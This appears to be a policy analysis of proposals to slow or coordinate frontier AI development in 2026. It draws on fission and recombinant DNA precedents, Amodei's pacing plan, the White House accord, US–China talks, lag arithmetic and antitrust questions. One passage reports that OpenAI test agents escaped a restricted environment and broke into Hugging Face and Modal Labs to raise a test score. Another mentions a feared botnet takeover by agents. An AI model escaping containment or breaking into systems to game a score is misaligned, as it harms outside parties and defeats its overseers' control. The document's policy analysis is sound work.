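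Joliot's team published in March that fission does release neutrons. Szilard and Enrico Fermi had found the same thing in New York and asked their journal to hold their papers back. Their colleague Victor Weisskopf then cabled Paris to propose that journals delay printing such papers but record when they arrived, to protect the authors' claim to the discovery. British physicists were willing to cooperate. Joliot refused in early April, partly because newspapers had already reported some of the work, and the Americans then published too. Later that month his team estimated that each fission released 3.5 neutrons. Within days, scientists in Germany were writing to their government about nuclear explosives.

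The plan failed because it needed everyone's consent and one leading team refused. Several laboratories could also make the same measurement within weeks, so a team that withheld its result was likely to lose credit for it, and the result would probably come out anyway.

Secrecy worked better in 1940, when Europe was at war. The physicist Gregory Breit arranged for American journals to send uranium papers to a committee before printing them. Authors agreed to hold back important results, including Fermi's measurements on graphite as a material for reactors. The German occupation of Paris ended Joliot's part in the open competition. German physicists later made their own measurements, wrongly concluded that ordinary graphite would not work, and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this mistake delayed them.

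But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from Western journals. He concluded that the work had become secret and urged Stalin to start a bomb project.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining genes from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new toxin genes or resistance to antibiotics, until they understood the risks better. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

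The pause ended after seven months, when about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under safety precautions that matched the risk. Scher and colleagues note that the resulting guidelines still ruled out some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous organisms. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, made such precautions a condition of its grants.

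Several things made this pause easier than the one Szilard wanted. It was short and covered only a few kinds of experiment. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, most depended on public money, and no industry yet had products to sell. Scientists could also keep publishing, so nobody had to hide a discovery while a rival took the credit.

Researchers found it harder to comply once the rewards were larger. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the gene for insulin, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They later destroyed the clones and repeated the work with approved material.

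AI research today is more like fission research in 1939 than genetics in 1974. Competing teams can often reach the same result within months, and a single refusal can defeat a voluntary plan. The companies have far more money at stake than Berg's colleagues did, and MIRI asks for decades of restraint instead of seven months.

MIRI's draft relies on controlling chips, much as later nuclear agreements relied on controlling uranium and plutonium. But the amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb can't fall far, because physics sets a minimum, while every algorithmic improvement reduces the number of chips needed for a given model.

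## Coordination short of a halt

No government has adopted a treaty like MIRI's. During 2026, AI companies, their employees and the US and Chinese governments discussed weaker measures to slow AI development or make it safer without stopping it. So far, most are not binding, and few would directly affect how a method or a model spreads.

### A letter, an essay and an accord

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how Claude was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic also suggested "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause AI development, but Scientific American found that the proposal lacked detail.

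The idea gained support in July, after agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a restricted environment. The agents broke into Hugging Face and another company, Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a security test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week after OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter asked the US government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The signatories wanted the tools to exist in case a slowdown became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate one, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind,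 OpenAI, and Meta*.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi counted 1,224 signatures the next day and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter. By early August, when the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote about it, the letter had 1,324 signatures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Signing did not commit the employees or their companies to anything.

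On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons are that AI has begun to speed up AI research and that the Hugging Face attack could have been far worse with more capable agents. He worries that within six to 12 months a group of such agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He doesn't derive this forecast from a measurement.

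His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside experts the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its training and safety practices. Banks sometimes have government supervisors on site in a similar way.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
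3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same within hours. Evaluators could confirm that a company is keeping a promise to slow down, which its rivals cannot check, but evaluators would not stop methods from spreading. If the same organisation worked inside several companies, its staff would learn secrets from each, and their contracts would have to stop them from passing those secrets to competitors.

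The second step would reduce the number of new improvements that could spread, but companies have not agreed on any limits. The measures aimed most directly at limiting spread accompany the third step. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China, protect models better against theft, and act against unauthorised distillation.

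On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an external auditor, and put an independent committee of its board in charge. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord is not legally enforceable and the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended without signing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method.

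None of the four promises requires a company to slow down or restricts what it publishes. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The text does allow that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). On 3 December the signatories met officials and agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor by the end of 2026, and minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

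### The November proposals

On 30 November several companies asked for more. Amodei's second essay outlined a federal law that would include the 60- to 90-day wait before a new model may help develop the next. The law would also require companies to assess the risks before training a model and before using it internally, and to report serious incidents publicly, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The wait would slow each company's use of its own models to develop new ones, but a method could still pass between companies in the meantime.

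A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios column, describes both proposals.

A limit on capability, unlike MIRI's limit on training compute, does not weaken as methods improve. If a new optimizer lets a developer reach the capability threshold with a third of the compute, the threshold still applies. But regulators would need tests that show clearly when a model has crossed it, and Anthropic cited the lack of such tests as a reason for dropping its pledge to pause. Regulators would also have to find every developer that could reach the threshold, and more developers can reach it when a method needs less compute.

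Congress had passed no such law by the start of December. Ya Libnan also reports opposition inside the administration. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow but start-ups can't.

### The US–China dialogue

In late September, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both plans. The White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what each side would have to disclose, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes.

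In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that for such a channel to work, each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on which ones are serious enough to pass on. Triolo also thinks the channel will last only if it protects sensitive information. Otherwise, a useful report on an escaped agent might reveal how its developer trained it.

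US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured at least minimal safeguards but "hadn't gone into definitions" (translated from Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*).

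Neither the US nor China has promised to slow down. Bessent said the military understanding would not change their competition, and the US tightened its chip controls three days before the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said in the autumn that the September summit might already have achieved close to the most the relationship allows.

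| Measure | Whom it binds | Effect on spread |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nobody | None |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promises | None directly |
| Limits agreed by companies in democratic countries | Nobody yet | Fewer new methods to spread |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | None directly |
| US–China dialogue | Neither country, beyond talks and a planned channel | Could spread testing methods |
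| Amodei's proposed law | Nobody unless Congress passes it | Slower use of new models in research |
| OpenAI's proposed capability limits | Nobody yet | Fewer advanced models to copy |
| US chip controls | Chip sellers and Chinese customers, by law | Less compute for using a copied method |

Only the chip controls have legal force. They limit what a Chinese developer can do with an idea, but they do not keep the idea from crossing a border.

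### How long a joint slowdown can last

Amodei thinks an "extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. He also thinks companies could gain this time by agreement without losing the US lead. Whether they could depends on how soon a developer outside the agreement would reach those levels.

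Open-weight models have recently been about four months behind the leading companies' models on average. If the leaders would reach a dangerous capability in 12 months at their normal pace, a follower with that lag that kept its normal pace would reach it in month 16. The leaders can therefore delay the world's first such system by at most four months, whether they stop completely for four months or work at three-quarters speed throughout. If they take an extra year, the follower gets there eight months before them.

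The leaders gain more time if followers depend on them. Let L be the lag, T the time the leaders would need at their normal pace, and f the share of its normal pace that a follower can keep up once it has no better model to learn from. The follower needs L months to reach the leaders' present level and T/f months for the rest, so the delay the leaders can afford is

D = L + T/f − T

For T = 12 months, this gives:

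| Lag | Follower keeps its full pace | Three-quarters of its pace | Half its pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 10 months | 18 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 16 months | 24 months |

With a four-month lag, the leaders get an extra year only if followers slow to 60% of their normal pace, and two extra years only if they slow to below 40%. The six- and 12-month lags are the ends of Amodei's own estimate of the gap between US and Chinese models. With a 12-month lag, he could have his extra year even if China kept its full pace. Nobody has measured f, and the evidence on whether followers need leaders is weak on both sides.

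The comparison also assumes that scores on general tests reflect the dangerous capability fairly well, but open models are further behind on cyber tasks (up to seven months). It assumes that the leaders release nothing new during the slowdown; followers could learn from anything they did release. It treats progress as steady, but if AI speeds up research, a four-month lead could be worth more than it is now. Better chip controls could lengthen L, and a stolen model could reduce it to almost nothing.

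A slowdown can last only until the nearest developer outside the agreement catches up, so membership matters. The leading US companies are only a few months apart, so leaving one of them out would limit the slowdown to a few months. mtslive's *America First* considers whether the United States could slow down alone. If no other country can build a frontier model, the case for waiting until China agrees is much weaker. But a country that can't build one today might still catch up with companies that have slowed down.

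Even a secure lead doesn't remove the temptation to cheat. Axios compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The pay-offs below are invented, and company A's are listed first.

| | B keeps to the slower pace | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to the slower pace | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down too. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down.

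This can change if A and B face the same choice repeatedly. If A cheats and B finds out, both race from then on, so A gains one unit in the first round and loses one in every later round. Slowing down is then worthwhile if A expects at least one more round on average, which is the case when each round has at least a 50% chance of leading to another. Embedded evaluators would help because a developer that cheated would have less time to benefit before its rivals found out.

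But a known end date would undermine the agreement. If everyone expects an outside developer to catch up in month four, each company has a reason to start racing in month three. Its rivals can work this out too, so they have a reason to start in month two. A slowdown is more stable when the companies don't know exactly how much time they have, or when a law punishes the first to race.

### Agreements between rivals

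Companies that coordinate a slowdown may also break competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to improve a product more slowly could be one. In 1969 the US government sued American carmakers for agreeing to delay the development of pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting guilt and accepted a ban on such agreements.

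A safety motive may not be a sufficient defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Courts would reject the same argument from AI companies that defended a slowdown by saying that competition makes AI dangerous, though they might be more willing to accept a narrow safety standard.

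Subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google in the federal court for northern California on 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, according to The Intelligencer's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They allege that on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly backed the essay, the companies agreed to slow down. ChinaTechNews' *For once, Big Tech agreed on something* (2026) reports that they also cite the July letter as an early sign of coordination and claim that paying customers received less than they should have.

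These are allegations, and public support for an essay is weak evidence of an agreement. Amodei's first step does not limit what any company sells, and companies can lawfully slow down if each decides to do so independently. The second step is riskier. Amodei calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they need government support. *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) reports that competition lawyers have raised the same concern.

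Rival companies may jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would restrict competition. Congress could also exempt a slowdown from the Sherman Act. The Defense Production Act already lets officials sponsor certain voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a defence if someone sues them. A president's signature on a voluntary accord does not by itself give companies this protection. Companies can therefore call for a slowdown more easily under the law than they can arrange one privately.

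### The case for secrecy

A company could also try to extend its lead by telling its rivals less. In the formula above, if secrecy lengthens the lag from four months to six, the leaders can delay two months longer at any value of f. Secrecy may also lower f, since followers can't distil from a model they can't use or imitate a method they don't know exists.

Musk's response to the September essay comes close to this. He thought that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, Anthropic says that democracies must lead in AI and that their task is largely to avoid helping China catch up. For supporters of this view, keeping a secret for even a few months matters because leads are so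 short. DeepSeek released a reasoning model comparable to OpenAI's o1 only about four months after o1 came out.

But secrecy gives a company time without making it use that time for safety. A company that withholds its best model can still use it to develop the next one, and may then move faster than if it were serving customers. Secrecy helps slow development only when combined with a limit on internal use, such as Amodei's waiting period, and outsiders can't tell whether a company is respecting that limit unless someone inside reports on it.

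### The case against secrecy

Safety methods spread by the same routes as methods that increase capability. Amodei says Anthropic set out to start a "race to the top", in which other companies adopt its published safety work. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he also asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. This is his account of his own company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible. It would work only for practices known outside the company.

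A company could publish its safety work and withhold the rest of its research, but the two overlap. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI follow human intentions, and companies then used it to turn language models into popular products. A method that shows staff why a model fails can also help them make the model more capable.

Outsiders also need information to judge whether a company or a government is acting responsibly. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent in September, several groups asked Trump to publish the rules for his administration's confidential process for reviewing frontier models and to develop those rules openly. Under a confidential process, officials would get early access to the strongest models while voters and independent researchers knew little about the terms. The few people who can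 use a secret model gain more power over everyone else as the model becomes more capable.

Anthropic's disclosure of 30 November shows that a company has options between full publication and silence. Its Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards, and Anthropic told the public about the attack without releasing the models. According to Ya Libnan, experts said the attack would take an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. Disclosure gave them a chance to prepare, but it also told others where to look, so it makes most sense when defenders can act faster than attackers can rediscover the result.

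### Using the lag to build defences

Some researchers think governments should plan for dangerous capabilities to spread. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues for this in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She wants society to prepare during the "adaptation buffer", her term for the delay between a capability's first appearance and the point at which almost anyone can afford it.

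She considers this more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to keep the capability from spreading. As a capability becomes cheaper, a government that wants to contain it has to watch more people and smaller computers. MIRI's draft already covers clusters of 17 chips, and better methods would push that limit lower. Preparation doesn't require this surveillance. It could mean finding and repairing flaws in software and, for biology, checking orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment.

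Pilz, Heim and Brown recommend combining both approaches. Because large developers usually reach new capabilities first, they should test their models for emerging risks, share what they learn and release the models carefully. This would give governments warning of new capabilities before they spread. Governments should develop defences against harmful models and still try to restrict the spread of especially dangerous capabilities. On this view, a short delay is valuable even if the capability eventually becomes available to everyone.

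Altman, quoted by Axios, gave a similar reason for pacing development: time "for society to harden around some of these new capability levels". But a slowdown and an adaptation buffer can compete for the same months. In the example above, the leaders would normally have the dangerous capability in month 12 and the follower in month 16, which gives defenders four months to work with the leaders' model. If the leaders slow down and arrive in month 15, they gain three months for alignment research but leave defenders only one. Only a longer lag, or measures that also slow the follower, would provide more time for both.

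Four months may also be too short. A large software company can repair a flaw in days, but hospitals often keep old equipment for years, and a new vaccine needs trials and factories. Defenders can start before a capability appears if they can predict it, and much of this defensive work is useful whatever happens with AI. The approach is least convincing for a capability that has no good defence. It also does little about a system that its own developer can't control, since that danger begins at the frontier, before anything has spread.

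### Defenders of open models

Companies and developers who favour open models do not see the spread of improvements mainly as a problem. In July 2026 some of them signed an open letter praising "a long tradition of learning from, building upon, and improving existing technologies", a tradition they link to the success of open-source software. On this view, a student who improves on an earlier model is doing what engineers have always done, and stopping them would protect the companies already ahead.

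They also argue that open models give users more control and researchers more access. A hospital or government that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send private data to a supplier, and no supplier can raise the price or cut it off. Independent researchers can examine an open model's weights and test it in ways that a seller might not allow. If only a few companies had strong models, everyone else would have to trust them. People defending small organisations against attacks need capable tools as much as the attackers do.

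Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign the letter and published its own position three days later. Amodei repeated his warnings about authoritarian governments and attackers who misuse models, and called for action against large-scale distillation. Anthropic also said it had never advocated a ban on open weights. The two sides therefore agree more about the law than their language suggests, but they disagree about whether learning from a competitor's model without permission is theft or normal progress.

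Sacks's objection to Amodei's proposed law comes from a similar concern. He argues that audits and risk assessments are fixed costs, which a large company can spread over one family of models but businesses that adapt many small models would pay repeatedly. Congress could reduce this problem by applying the law only to models above a certain level of compute or capability. Supporters of regulation reply that some small models are dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. An exemption wide enough to satisfy Sacks would leave part of the spread that worries them unregulated.

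### Opponents of any slowdown

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's proposal in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins". If the first country to build advanced AI gains a lasting advantage, every month of delay risks losing it, and an agreement that a rival might break is worse than none. In Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good" and opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said that people had to be careful with it. Bessent argues that the American lead improves safety, because US companies can defend against dangerous Chinese models only if they stay ahead.

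Chinese critics distrust the same proposal for the opposite reason. *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold China back "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", Alberto reports. Amodei does want to combine cooperation with chip controls that preserve the US lead. From Beijing, this looks like a request to help slow AI development while accepting second place. The controls may provide the time a slowdown needs, but they also give China less reason to join one.

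Other critics think pacing is too weak. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Ya Libnan reports that some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely.

In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi traces much of this disagreement to different expectations about how quickly AI will improve. People who expect steady, modest progress think a slowdown would achieve little and would clearly delay medicines and lose business. Others expect AI to automate its own research within a year or two, so they see the four-month lead as nearly all the time left.
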